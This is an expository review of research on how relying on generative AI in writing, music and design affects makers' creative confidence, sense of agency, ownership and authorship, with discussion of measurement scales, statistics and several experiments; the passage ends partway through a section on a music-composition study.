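# Over-reliance on AI in creative work and its effect on makers' confidence and sense of agency

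## What confidence, agency and over-reliance mean in creative work

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or music in response to a request. Many people now write, compose and design with it. Over-reliance on AI in creative work means relying on this software in a way that leaves the maker worse off in some way. People may finish more work but trust their own judgement less, or feel that what they finished isn't theirs. Researchers have borrowed most of their terms for this from older work on phobias, button presses and flat-pack furniture, and often use them loosely. Many of the 102 papers reviewed in *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a survey of research on how people use computers, discuss the self only in vague and abstract terms.

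An ordinary example helps to distinguish the terms. A woman writing a short story isn't quite happy with a paragraph describing a railway station at night, so she asks a chatbot to rewrite it. The new version is smoother. She puts it in the story, changes two words and carries on. That evening she rereads her own version, finds it clumsy, and wonders whether she could have fixed it herself.

### Five things that might have changed

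Her doubt that evening concerns self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, separated this from beliefs about outcomes. The writer may be quite sure that one good concrete detail would fix the paragraph (an outcome expectation) and still doubt that she can find it (an efficacy expectation). Self-efficacy also differs from self-esteem, as the entry *Self-efficacy* in the *International Encyclopedia of Education* also notes. She can think well of herself and still believe she is bad at writing descriptions. When the task is to produce new and useful ideas or works, this belief is called creative self-efficacy.

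When a writer uses a chatbot, "I can write this story" can mean two things. Unaided confidence is her belief that she can write it alone, and aided confidence is her belief that she can write it with AI. Bandura met a similar problem in studies of therapy. When researchers asked patients how much they expected to benefit from a treatment, the patients mostly assumed that the treatment itself would produce the benefit, and their answers mixed hope, wishful thinking and faith in the therapist. A writer who feels confident about her next story with a chatbot open may likewise be counting partly on the chatbot, which is one reason the wording of confidence scales matters.

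Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines sense of agency as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. People have this feeling while they act, whereas self-efficacy concerns what they could do in the future. Some people hold general beliefs about control as firmly as a personality trait, but *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* treats sense of agency as a state that can fluctuate. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* distinguishes the immediate feeling of control during an act from the judgement a person makes about it afterwards. If a researcher asks a writer at bedtime how much control she had, she can only give a judgement, and her beliefs about chatbots will influence it.

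Most laboratory work on agency has used simple tasks, such as pressing a button that produces a tone. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that these tasks leave out the part of agency that matters most with AI, and proposes three levels: agency over the decision, over the bodily action and over the outcome. Suppose a writer uses AI to revise a paragraph that ends on a porter sweeping the platform, and the new version ends on the rain. She pressed every key herself, and the paragraph changed when she wanted it to, but she may not have decided to change the ending. On Kong's account, she can feel fully in control of the act while the software has shaped the intention behind it.

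Kong presents this as a proposal and suggests experiments that could test it. An obvious objection is that writers have always got their endings from editors, teachers and other people's novels. Kong answers that older sources, including experts, offer fairly fixed content, whereas a chatbot adapts to each reaction while the person is still making up their mind. That seems right about books but is less convincing about editors, who also adapt to a writer's reactions as they talk.

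Psychological ownership is the feeling that a thing is one's own, whatever the law says. People develop it for immaterial objects as well as material ones, according to Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, so a paragraph qualifies. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, take from that tradition three routes by which the feeling grows: controlling the thing, coming to know it intimately, and investing oneself in it. The writer did all of this with her clumsy version and hardly any of it with the replacement. (She might still have got there by choosing among ten rewrites and reworking the winner. Hong and colleagues stress that selecting and editing can open the same routes.)

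Authorship concerns who made the work or claims to have made it, as shown by the name at the top of a story or the share of the words the writer produced. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far the writer uses the AI's output or lets it decide. A writer can rely heavily on a chatbot and have no particular feelings about it.

People often feel in control of creative work without feeling that the result is theirs. Hong and colleagues imagine an essay workshop whose members agree beforehand on two possible credits. A member can be credited as an editor, or as the author of a personal essay if she experiences it as her own. One member directs the AI, selects among the passages it generates and revises them heavily. She feels in control of every change but reports that the finished essay doesn't feel like hers. Her sense of agency is intact, but under the workshop's rules she qualifies for the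 editor credit and not the author credit.

In the reverse case, called the ghostwriter effect, people claim authorship of AI-generated text while reporting little ownership of it. Similar splits occur without computers. When a manager approves an email that a secretary wrote, the secretary may well feel that the email is hers, but the manager still has to answer for it. Someone can also work for days on a task that leaves no room for choice and feel very little agency. So people who report less ownership when they write with AI are not necessarily less confident, and a study has to measure both ownership and confidence to draw conclusions about both.

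### Over-reliance when there is no right answer

In most research, over-reliance means accepting an AI's suggestions even when they are incorrect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used a language model to sort reports of AI incidents, instructing it to count cases where people followed recommendations blindly, failed to check outputs that turned out to be wrong, or let the AI decide alone when the situation needed human judgement. An AI error on its own didn't count. A definition like this works well for a doctor using a diagnostic program, because both the doctor's diagnosis and the program's can be checked against whether the patient has a tumour.

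Now apply it to the railway station. The writer accepted a paragraph that ends on the rain. Which error did she make?

One way out is to smuggle a right answer back in. For *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers adapted the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test in which people list new uses for a household object, here a paperclip. An AI window offered ready-made suggestions, half of them plausible and ten of them impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Participants could copy as many as they liked without penalty, and the researchers defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions in the final list. That is easy to count, and it does catch people who paste without reading. But think of a participant who copies every plausible suggestion and contributes nothing of her own. Her over-reliance score is zero. (The impossible list also includes screwing in loose screws, which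 anyone who has mended spectacles with a bent paperclip might dispute.)

Judges' ratings don't solve the problem either. A poem has no right answer, but some poems are better than others, so one could call reliance excessive when it makes the poem worse. This definition doesn't cover the writer's worry, because her paragraph may have improved and she is worried about something other than its quality.

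In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) use "adoption" as a neutral word for AI output that ends up in a person's text, and reserve "overreliance" for cases where someone has shown harm. They suggest that adoption becomes a concern when the writer doesn't know how far the AI has shaped the text, when it defeats the purpose of the task (such as a school essay meant to draw out the pupil's own reasoning), or when the text misrepresents what the writer thinks. In each case the harm depends on how the text relates to somebody's purposes, not on whether it matches a correct answer. Over-reliance in creative work is then reliance that deprives the maker of something they would want to keep. At least three things could fit that description, and each calls for different evidence.

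A maker may accept a suggestion she would not otherwise have chosen. To show this, a researcher needs to establish what she would have chosen, either by recording her intentions before any suggestion appears or by comparing her with similar people who never saw one. Suppose she meant to end her piece with the porter but ended it with the rain. Even with her intentions on record, the result would look the same whether the suggestion wore her down or showed her something better. Asking her some days later which ending she prefers, with the two unlabelled, would help to distinguish these explanations.

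A maker may hand over decisions that she wanted to make. People differ in which decisions those are, so the researcher has to ask beforehand. A songwriter who cares about the words and not the chords gives up no decision she wanted to make when software picks the chords. The researcher then has to trace who made each decision, which can't be done by counting borrowed words. One story could consist largely of AI sentences that follow the writer's plan exactly, while another is entirely in the writer's own words but takes its ending from the AI. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that an outline from an AI may leave few traces in the wording and still supply the argument.

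A maker who relies on AI may also lose the ability to work alone. Detecting this requires a test without the AI, ideally before and after a period of use, and a comparison group that worked unaided over the same period. Researchers need to assess the quality of the work as well as reported confidence, because either could fall without the other. If the AI group improves, but by less than the comparison group, that is a missed gain rather than a loss, though it may matter a good deal to a student. A loss counts as over-reliance only if the maker wants the ability, and many photographers, for example, don't want to develop film.

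Any of these could develop gradually. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) draws on design research to argue that AI tends to give satisfying results early on, that people form a good opinion of it, and that its speed then tempts them to use its output directly, and to do so more and more often. If so, an experiment that lasts one afternoon will mostly capture the early, satisfying stage.

### Bandura's four sources

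Bandura's account of where self-efficacy comes from gives reasons to expect that AI could either raise or lower makers' confidence. He based it on phobia treatments, where success is easy to see because the patient either can or can't approach the animal. The account applies less clearly to stories and songs, because writers often can't tell whether they have succeeded, but its four sources of self-efficacy are still easy to recognise in creative work.

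Mastery experience, or succeeding at a task through one's own effort, is the strongest source of self-efficacy. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially early on, but overcoming a setback can strengthen persistence.

Watching others is a weaker source of confidence because it relies on comparing oneself with them and thinking that if they can do it, perhaps I can too. Phobic patients gained more from watching people struggle and get through than from watching experts who made it look easy, and it also helped if the people they watched were similar to them.

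Encouragement also builds confidence only weakly on its own, because it gives people no experience to base that confidence on, and failure can quickly undo it. But people who are told they are capable and also get temporary help are likely to try harder than people who get only the help.

Then there is bodily and emotional state. Someone who is tense reads the tension as a sign that she isn't up to the task.

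People interpret events from all four sources before they draw conclusions about themselves, and in particular they decide what deserves the credit. A success does more for people's self-efficacy when they attribute it to skill rather than to luck or what Bandura calls "special external aids". The more extensive the aids, the more likely people are to credit them. A failure does the most damage when people blame their own ability.

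### Effort and the IKEA effect

Bandura's theory concerns what people believe they can do. The usual reference for how they feel about what they made is the IKEA effect, the extra value people place on products they assembled themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, gave 52 students a storage box, either to assemble or already built, and let them bid real money for it. Builders bid 78 cents on average and non-builders 48. In a second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for their own. Strangers bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for ones skilled folders had made.

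Labour increased how much people valued an object only if the object ended up complete. Students who built a small Lego set bid twice as much for their own set as for their partner's (84 cents against 42), but among students who built a set and then took it apart, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 14 cents. This last group had handled the bricks for longer, so contact alone can't explain the builders' higher bids. In another experiment, people who had to stop two steps short of finishing a box bid 59 cents for it, while those who finished bid $1.46.

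Norton and colleagues measured how much people would pay for the object and how much they liked it. Hong and colleagues point out that neither measure establishes psychological ownership, the feeling that the object is one's own, let alone a good claim to authorship. The objects were also cheap, and the builders followed instructions. It is an open question whether the effect carries over to a poem, where the labour consists largely of making decisions.

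### What AI might do to the maker

The pessimistic hypothesis is that AI weakens the same sources of confidence. If the AI writes the paragraph, the writer gains no mastery experience. She can credit the AI if the paragraph turns out well, but can blame only herself when she later fails without it. The AI is also a poor model to learn from, because it produces a fluent page in seconds with no visible struggle, much like the experts from whom phobic patients learned least, and her own draft looks worse beside it. The chatbot's praise is easily given, and her next failure will cancel its effect. Because she has put in little effort, she also has little reason to feel that the result is hers. These problems should get worse as the automation level rises, meaning that the system does a larger share of the creative work without the person.

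Bandura's work also gives the optimistic hypothesis fairly strong support. The treatment he favoured, participant modelling, relied on many aids. Therapists demonstrated the feared activity, broke it into graded steps and performed it with the patient, so that people who could not have managed alone succeeded from the start. Bandura explicitly questioned the view that people must work unaided to become convinced of their competence. On this hypothesis, a chatbot could help a beginner past the early failures that do the most harm, give feedback when no teacher is available, and supply a skill she lacks, such as drawing or orchestration, so that she can use the ones she has. It may also make starting less daunting and help her finish, which matters because Norton and colleagues' evidence suggests that making something does not increase people's affection for it if they leave it unfinished.

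In participant modelling, the therapists withdrew their aids as the treatment went on, and then arranged for patients to succeed by themselves. An ordinary chatbot is as available on the hundredth story as on the first, so the maker has to decide for herself when to stop using it. The optimistic hypothesis therefore applies to help that is gradually withdrawn, or that the maker uses in a way that leaves her something to succeed at. Collaborative use, in which she supplies, judges and revises the ideas herself, might qualify. Passive use, in which she has the AI produce the work and accepts it with little or no change, looks like joint performance with a therapist who never withdraws the help.

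Comparing their work with the AI's fluent page could also discourage some writers and not others. People learn about themselves from others who resemble them. A writer who sees the chatbot as a kind of colleague may therefore take its ease as a sign that she is too slow, while one who sees it as a machine may find its speed no more discouraging than a calculator's.

The two theories differ on what effort does. Norton and colleagues argue that people value a product more when they have put effort into finishing it. Bandura argues that success with little effort suggests high ability, and so builds self-efficacy more than the same success after a long struggle, provided that the person credits herself and the task wasn't trivially easy. A tool that saves effort could therefore leave the writer more confident but less attached to her story. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion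 by different reasoning in *The convergence paradox*. They treat reliance on AI as what Bandura called proxy agency, roughly getting results through powers other than one's own, and suppose that people come to see AI as giving everyone much the same kind of answer. A competent result then feels safely within reach, which raises people's confidence in producing one through AI, but it also feels as if it could be anyone's, which lowers their sense of authorship.

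The argument is conceptual and has no new data behind it, but it shows why a rise in confidence is ambiguous evidence. Both hypotheses allow people's confidence in working with AI to rise, but they differ on confidence in working without it. If the pessimistic hypothesis is right, people who have worked with AI should end up less sure of what they can do alone than people who worked without it. If the optimistic one is right, they should end up surer, especially if they began as novices and the help was gradually withdrawn.

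## How confidence, agency and reliance are measured

Findings on whether people become more or less confident in what they can do alone depend partly on how researchers measure confidence. Researchers mostly ask people about it directly. They have adapted nearly all of their questions from research outside AI, including studies of employees, hypnosis, smartphone addiction and brand loyalty, by changing a few words.

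### The questionnaires

Tierney and Farmer published the best-known short scale of creative self-efficacy in 2002, for research on employees. People rate its three items from 1 to 5. *A systems approach to creative flourishing* quotes one of them: "I have confidence in my ability to solve problems creatively". The main alternative is the Short Scale of Creative Self, which has 11 items. Six cover self-efficacy (for example, "I trust my creative abilities") and five cover creative identity, or how much being creative matters to a person's self-image.

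In *Measuring Creative Self-Efficacy*, Shaw, Kapnek and Morelli (2021) gave the six self-efficacy items to US college students. The items formed a single dimension, measured it with adequate precision and worked equally well for men and women. The scale is well constructed, but it is poorly suited to people who have just spent an afternoon using a chatbot. "I have proved many times that I can cope with difficult situations" is about the past, and one afternoon won't change the answer much. Another item has people compare their imagination with their friends', so a score could fall because their friends have started using AI. None of the six items specifies whether help counts.

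Some researchers add up all 11 items, as in *Shared variance in creative self-beliefs*. If a writer has lost confidence in her abilities but cares about writing as much as ever, the combined score would reflect only about half of her loss. A question about the task at hand is better for measuring short-term changes. *The Influence of Trait and State Creative Self-Efficacy on Creative Behavior* used the six items to measure people's lasting beliefs and one item, "I believe I can provide novel answers", to measure their confidence at that moment.

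Agency scales also differ in whether they measure a lasting or a momentary sense of control. For *The Sense of Agency Scale*, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) wrote 36 statements about people's general experience of control and kept 13, including "I am in full control of what I do" and "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". The answers of 236 students fitted two underlying beliefs, a sense of being in charge and a sense of being driven, better than the single belief the researchers had expected. The two correlated at only −0.39. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their scores correlated at 0.78 and 0.74 with the earlier ones. This stability makes the scale useful for measuring a settled belief, but it is a reason to use a different measure when studying how a chatbot affected a writer on a particular day.

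People complete the Sense of Agency Rating Scale (SOARS) about a specific experience they have just had. Polito and colleagues developed it for research on hypnosis. Its ten items fall into two groups, involuntariness (including "I chose how to respond", where agreement lowers the score) and effortlessness (including "My experiences and actions occurred effortlessly"). *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment* reworded three items so that the scale could apply to any task.

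Under hypnosis, effortlessness is a reasonable sign of lost agency, because someone whose arm floats upwards without effort doesn't feel that they are raising it. But people use writing tools to make writing easier. If a researcher keeps the effortlessness items, any tool that saves effort will lower the agency score, even for a writer who feels completely in control. This matters for *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026), an experiment on composing with AI that adapted the SOARS approach into eight items about music.

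To measure psychological ownership, most researchers draw on seven items that Van Dyne and Pierce published in 2004. Those items were about employers, for example "This is MY organization". The music experiment used six items in the same tradition, about the finished piece. This wording is more ambiguous for a song than for a company. An employee who calls a company "mine" isn't claiming to have built it, but "this is my song" can mean that I wrote it, chose it or have grown fond of it.

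Wen, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, measured AI dependence with eight items from a smartphone addiction scale, replacing the phone with AI. The items include "I rely too much on AI" and "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". They measure loss of control and withdrawal, so they miss a novelist who calmly lets a chatbot decide all her endings. Respondents must also judge whether their reliance is "too much". A person with little confidence may be quicker to agree that it is, even if she uses AI no more than her colleagues do, and the researcher will then find that dependence goes with low confidence.

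Many studies of AI ask one question per concept instead of using long scales. Researchers can then ask it repeatedly while people work, but the results depend heavily on the wording, and researchers attach the same label to different questions. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) measured ownership by asking people how much they felt like the author of the text. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) measured it by asking "To whom should this text belong", with answers on a line from "me" to "AI". Someone who thinks that buyers should own what they buy could answer "me" without feeling like the author. The line also lets a writer assign more ownership to the AI only by assigning less to herself, so she cannot answer that the text belongs fully to both of them, or to nobody.

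### Confident alone, confident with AI

Suppose the writer with the railway station rates her confidence in finishing a good story at 5 out of 7, whether she works alone or with a chatbot. After a month of using the chatbot, she has learned what it is good at, so her confidence in working with it rises to 6. She has also stopped working through descriptions herself, and her confidence in working alone falls to 4.

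The questionnaire item "I trust my creative abilities" doesn't specify whether the person is working with AI. A writer may have become more confident when she uses a chatbot and less confident when she doesn't, so her answer will depend on which situation she pictures. If a researcher averages the answers of people who picture different situations, the opposite changes may well cancel out, leading the researcher to conclude wrongly that AI has no effect on confidence.

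Surveys can avoid this ambiguity by asking people separately how confident they are working with AI and without it. Park and colleagues asked only about unaided confidence in a study of 302 people writing argumentative essays with GPT-4.1. Their question specified "on your own", and the answers drifted down during the session, while ratings of trust in the AI drifted up. Trust in the AI isn't quite the same as confidence in working with it, because a writer can trust a chatbot to do its part and still doubt that she can write a good essay with it.

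### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Nearly every study that uses a scale reports a number called Cronbach's alpha, usually with a remark that it is high. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together. If the items have similar spreads, it depends on only two things, the number of items *k* and the average correlation *r* between pairs of items:

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

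Alpha was 0.88 for He's eight agency items, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between items. People who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. Alpha also rises when a researcher adds more items of the same kind. With an average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56, and twelve give 0.84.

The formula for alpha doesn't take into account what the items are about. Eight statements about how pleasant the session was would probably produce a high alpha too, even if the scale were labelled "Sense of Agency". *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) measured people's connection to their creative works with seven items adapted from research on brands. "Brand X reflects who I am" became "This creation reflects who I am". Alpha was 0.97 for works made with AI. By the formula, this means that the items correlated at about 0.82 on average, so people were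 more or less answering the same question seven times. The new items may well be good measures of connection, but the high alpha isn't evidence of that.

To show that a scale measures agency, a researcher has to show that scores change with people's control and not with something else, such as the quality of the result. In the music experiment, agency scores fell as the software took over more of the composing. But ratings of effort and ownership also fell, so the experiment can't show whether the agency items measured control, effort or ownership.

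### Do people tell agency, control and ownership apart?

If people give the same answer to questions about agency, control, ownership and authorship, researchers may be measuring one feeling under four names. The most striking numbers on this come from a very small trial. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, had eight people from within Google DeepMind try a tool for making images, stories and videos. The participants rated its effect on each of the four from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented). Across people, average ratings of agency correlated at 0.83 with ownership, 0.94 with authorship and 0.95 with control. (The label on the table is slightly confusing, since it presents agency as one of four "agency dimensions". The other three are ownership, control and authorship.)

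With eight people, the usual 95% interval around the 0.83 correlation between agency and ownership runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be modest or nearly perfect. The high correlations suggest that the four measures may capture the same feeling, but the sample is too small to tell.

Averaging also inflates the correlations. Each participant's averages covered several features of the tool and four aspects of the work, from the original idea to the final result, so someone who liked the tool in general would score high on everything. When Wang and Pushkarna paired the individual ratings instead, agency correlated at 0.60 with ownership and 0.63 with authorship, but still at 0.83 with control. The 152 pairs for agency and ownership all came from the same eight people. The form may also have raised the correlations, because participants filled in four consecutive grids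 with the same rows and the same five columns, which made it easy to tick the same column all the way down.

A high correlation means that people who rated one thing higher than other participants did also tended to rate the second higher, not that they gave both the same rating. For the tool as a whole, agency averaged 4.09 and authorship 2.75, so participants on average felt that the tool had increased their agency and slightly reduced their authorship. One participant explained that authorship doesn't change because "I am still the author regardless", so for that person the authorship question had little to do with the tool.

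Agency and control may be harder to distinguish, perhaps because participants themselves link the two. When Wang and Pushkarna asked their eight participants to define sense of agency, six mentioned control over the process and three mentioned ownership.

The music experiment is more informative about ownership, because it had 162 participants and a proper scale for each concept. Agency and ownership correlated at 0.60. Noise in both scales lowers that figure, and the standard correction (dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas) raises it to 0.67. On that estimate, the two share a bit less than half of their variation. Both are worth measuring, but because such feelings overlap, a drop in all five of the feelings a study measures should not be counted as five separate findings.

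### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler and colleagues named the ghostwriter effect and gave an early demonstration of it. In July 2022, they had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a blog-style website. Each person wrote one postcard unaided. For the other three, GPT-3 supplied the text, and the person could change up to 30 words, choose one of three versions, or accept the text unchanged. The upload form had an empty box for the author's name.

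For all three kinds of AI postcard, people tended to say that the text should belong to the AI. But only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author box, and most put just their own name.

The same experiment separated control from ownership. People felt more in control when they could edit the postcard than when they could only choose one or take it. Their ownership ratings, however, did not differ reliably between the three AI conditions. Being allowed to change 30 words gave people some control over the text without making it noticeably theirs. (Thirty people is few enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected.)

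An empty author box is an odd way to measure whether people credit an AI, because people know to put a name in it. In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues ran a second study in which 96 new participants took a postcard unchanged and picked its author or authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of the 96, 71 credited the AI. In the first study, which used an empty box, only seven of 30 had done so for postcards they took unchanged. The two studies differed in other ways, but it seems likely that the list made most of the difference and that many people in the first study were not hiding the AI's role.

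The effect was smaller, but a quarter of participants still didn't credit the AI, and ownership ratings were only weakly related to whether people credited it (a correlation of 0.24). Each participant in the second study also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter named Sasha, although GPT-3 had written that one too. 79 of the 96 participants credited Sasha, and people felt slightly less ownership of "Sasha's" postcard than of the AI's. Ownership ratings therefore depend partly on whether people think someone else could own the work.

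A postcard about an imaginary trip is a minor creative work, and nobody received the cards. People may have stronger feelings when more is at stake. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Wasi and colleagues also found people willing to claim authorship of text they didn't feel they owned, and that people felt less ownership of AI-assisted poems than of AI-assisted emails.

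### How large a change has to be

People don't give exactly the same answer twice, even when nothing has changed. Someone whose confidence is steady might tick 5 before lunch and 6 after it. Before a researcher can say that a particular person has lost confidence, the drop has to be larger than this wobble. The usual yardstick is the minimal detectable change:

MDC95 = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

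The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the random error in one answer. Multiplying it by √2 accounts for the separate errors in the two answers being compared. Multiplying by 1.96 sets the threshold so that a person who hasn't changed will cross it only about 5% of the time.

Park and colleagues calculated a threshold of 2.08 points for a reliable change in confidence on a seven-point scale. This threshold is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, times the standard error of measurement, which must therefore have been about 0.75 points. A writer's drop from 6 to 5 during a session may therefore be measurement error. Because the scale uses whole numbers and requiring a three-point change would have missed many real changes, Park and colleagues counted changes of two points or more, which is slightly more lenient than the threshold they calculated.

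A group average can reveal much smaller changes than one person's scores can, because random errors mostly cancel out. If 100 people each have a standard error of 0.75, the noise in one person's change is 0.75 × √2, or about 1.06 points. The noise in the average change is a tenth of that, so an average drop of half a point would stand out clearly. People also differ in how much they really change, which widens the margin somewhat. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI writing help lowered average ownership scores by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and neither result is plausibly due to chance. But a score one point lower would not be enough to conclude that an individual participant had lost her sense of ownership.

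The fixed ends of a rating scale can also bias results. In Park and colleagues' study, the typical writer started at about 6 out of 7, so their confidence could fall by two points but not rise by two. Sorting people by whether they gained or lost confidence will then show more losses than gains, even if AI helps as many people as it harms.

### Errors that don't cancel out

Averaging over more people only cancels out errors that go in different directions. If most participants skew their answers the same way, even a study of ten thousand people will produce an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

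People may shade their answers to give researchers what they seem to want, which psychologists call a demand effect. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises this as a weakness of asking people about their agency at all. The Google DeepMind trial was especially exposed to it because participants heard before filling in the questionnaire that the study was about how the tool affected their sense of agency, and the tool came from their own institution. I think this probably affected the rating of 4.09 out of 5.

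Asking people to rate their confidence can also change it. Park and colleagues' participants had to rate their confidence in working alone before every new request to the AI, and the editor stayed locked until they did. Most said this made no difference, but 19.2% found it distracting or said it made them think harder about their choices. Writers might also begin to doubt that they can manage alone if they are asked about it repeatedly. A comparison group that gave ratings only at the beginning and end would help show whether repeated ratings have these effects.

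Stigma may also distort what people report about their use of AI. One of Draxler and colleagues' participants argued against disclosing AI help because "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered". Another, who favoured disclosure, said that keeping quiet feels a bit like cheating. These few remarks don't show how far stigma distorts answers in general, but it gives people an obvious motive to understate how much they used AI and overstate how much they did themselves. In a company that rewards staff for using AI, they could have the opposite motive.

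Even people who want to answer honestly may not remember which ideas were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each solution, doing each step sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they looked at their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and tried to recall where each idea and sentence had come from.

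Participants remembered the source best when they had done both steps alone. When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of correctly recalling the idea's source were 95% lower. For example, if someone would otherwise be right 95 times out of 100, which is odds of 19 to 1, a 95% reduction in those odds would leave them right slightly less than half the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

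Collaborative use consists of this kind of mixed work, so the people whose answers matter most may have the least reliable memories. The problem affects any survey with questions about last month's writing, as well as studies like *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, in which people looked back on works they had made and rated statements such as "I felt authentic".

### Measures that don't rely on asking

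Psychologists have a way to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to perceive the two as closer together in time than they were. This effect is called intentional binding, and many researchers treat a stronger effect as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. They also do this for presses without tones and tones without presses, which gives a baseline. If, compared with that baseline, a person places her key press 15 milliseconds later when a tone follows it, and places the tone 45 milliseconds earlier when her key press precedes it, the perceived gap between them has shrunk by 60 milliseconds.

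Binding is hard to fake to please a researcher, and it responds to automation. Tapal and colleagues describe an aircraft navigation task in which binding varied with how much manual control people felt they had. But they also report that binding repeatedly failed to correlate with what people said about their agency. In Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, participants controlled a virtual hand that followed their movements half of the time, after a period in which it had followed them always or never. Removing a short break between the two periods reversed the first period's effect on people's ratings of agency but not its effect on binding.

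Interpretations of this differ. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* concludes that implicit and explicit measures reflect partly separate systems, while *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* cautions that some binding may have nothing to do with agency. Kong's objection to button-press tasks also applies to creative work, because the writer with the railway station wants to know whether the ending was her decision, and no timing task measures that.

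Text overlap draws more directly on the writing itself. Park and colleagues first removed anything in the AI's replies that repeated what the writer had already told it. They then counted how many three-word sequences from the remaining AI text appeared in the finished essay. The phrase "rain fell on the empty platform" contains four such sequences. If a writer copies it but changes "the" to "an", only "rain fell on" still matches, so the overlap drops from 100% to 25%. To catch such light rewording, Park and colleagues also used a second AI model to score how similar the two texts were in meaning. This score can overstate reliance, because two people who write independently about the same question will also say similar things.

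The three-word count measures the share of the AI's text that ended up in the essay, not the share of the essay that came from the AI. A student who asks for five quite different drafts and hands in one of them untouched has an overlap of around 20%. If another student writes her own essay but asks for one sentence and uses it, her overlap is 100%. To measure how much of an essay is the writer's own, researchers would need to divide by the length of the essay instead.

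Edit logs record the order of events, which the overlap score leaves out. Park and colleagues' system stored each request and reply with the time and the state of the essay at that point. A researcher can use such a record to see whether a character was in a story before the AI made a suggestion, and whether the writer tried out a suggested ending for ten minutes or accepted it in two seconds. The log can't show why she accepted it or what she did in other windows, including asking a different chatbot.

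Unlike these measures, an unaided test would show whether the writer could have fixed the paragraph herself. A researcher could ask her to predict how good her next unaided description will be, have her write it, and have judges rate it without knowing which paragraphs came from people who had been using AI. If her prediction has dropped since last month but the judges' rating hasn't, she has lost confidence but not skill. If both have dropped, her doubts are accurate, and reassurance won't help her much.

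## Experiments that vary how much of the work the AI does

To find out whether AI itself changes how makers feel about their work, researchers have given people different amounts of AI help with the same task and compared how they said they felt afterwards. The tasks have included making music, poems, short articles, advertising headlines and lists of ideas. Because the sessions end soon after people finish the piece, researchers learn how people feel about something they have just made, but not whether they could make the next one alone.

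### Thirty seconds of music

He asked 162 university students in Henan, China, to compose a 30-second piece on the theme "Cyberpunk" in 20 minutes. Half had at least six years of formal musical training, and half had two years or less. They all worked in Ableton Live, a common music production program, with Magenta Studio, a set of plug-ins that generate notes and rhythms.

At the low automation level, the AI suggested chords or continued short passages, and the students wrote the melody and structure themselves. At the medium level, it generated motifs, rhythms or phrases, which the students reworked and fitted together. At the high level, it generated the whole 30 seconds from a prompt, and the students could then make one small change, either replacing a motif, deleting a segment or adjusting an instrument. Each level had 27 novices and 27 trained musicians, who afterwards rated their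 agency, ownership and mental effort on seven-point scales.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Low automation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, novices | 4.96 | 4.48 | 3.92 |
| Agency, trained | 5.18 | 4.63 | 3.45 |
| Ownership, novices | 4.92 | 4.57 | 4.03 |
| Ownership, trained | 5.23 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Effort, novices | 4.70 | 4.31 | 3.98 |
| Effort, trained | 4.96 | 4.38 | 3.28 |

Sense of agency fell by 1.04 points among novices and by 1.73 among trained musicians between the low and high levels of AI involvement. These drops are large, since scores within a group typically varied by about 0.9 points.

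The one-edit rule probably explains a good part of these results. A student who can adjust only one instrument in a finished piece has little control over it, whether an AI or a human stranger composed it. People who use a music generator at home can ask for more versions or take the result apart. The step from low to medium automation is more informative, because students at both levels could work on the music freely. Between those levels, agency fell by 0.48 points among novices and 0.55 among trained musicians, which is still about half of the typical spread.

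He had no group that composed without AI, so even the low level of AI help may have raised or lowered students' sense of agency compared with working alone. A novice who can't turn the tune in her head into notes may feel more in control when the software offers her chords. Nobody rated the music either, so we don't know whether the students who had the least say over their pieces ended up with better or worse ones.

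### Did the trained musicians lose more?

The trained musicians' agency started 0.22 points above the novices' and ended 0.47 points below, so it fell 0.69 points more. He attributes this to deskilling, arguing that automation helps novices past technical barriers but leaves trained musicians' abilities unused and threatens their identity as musicians.

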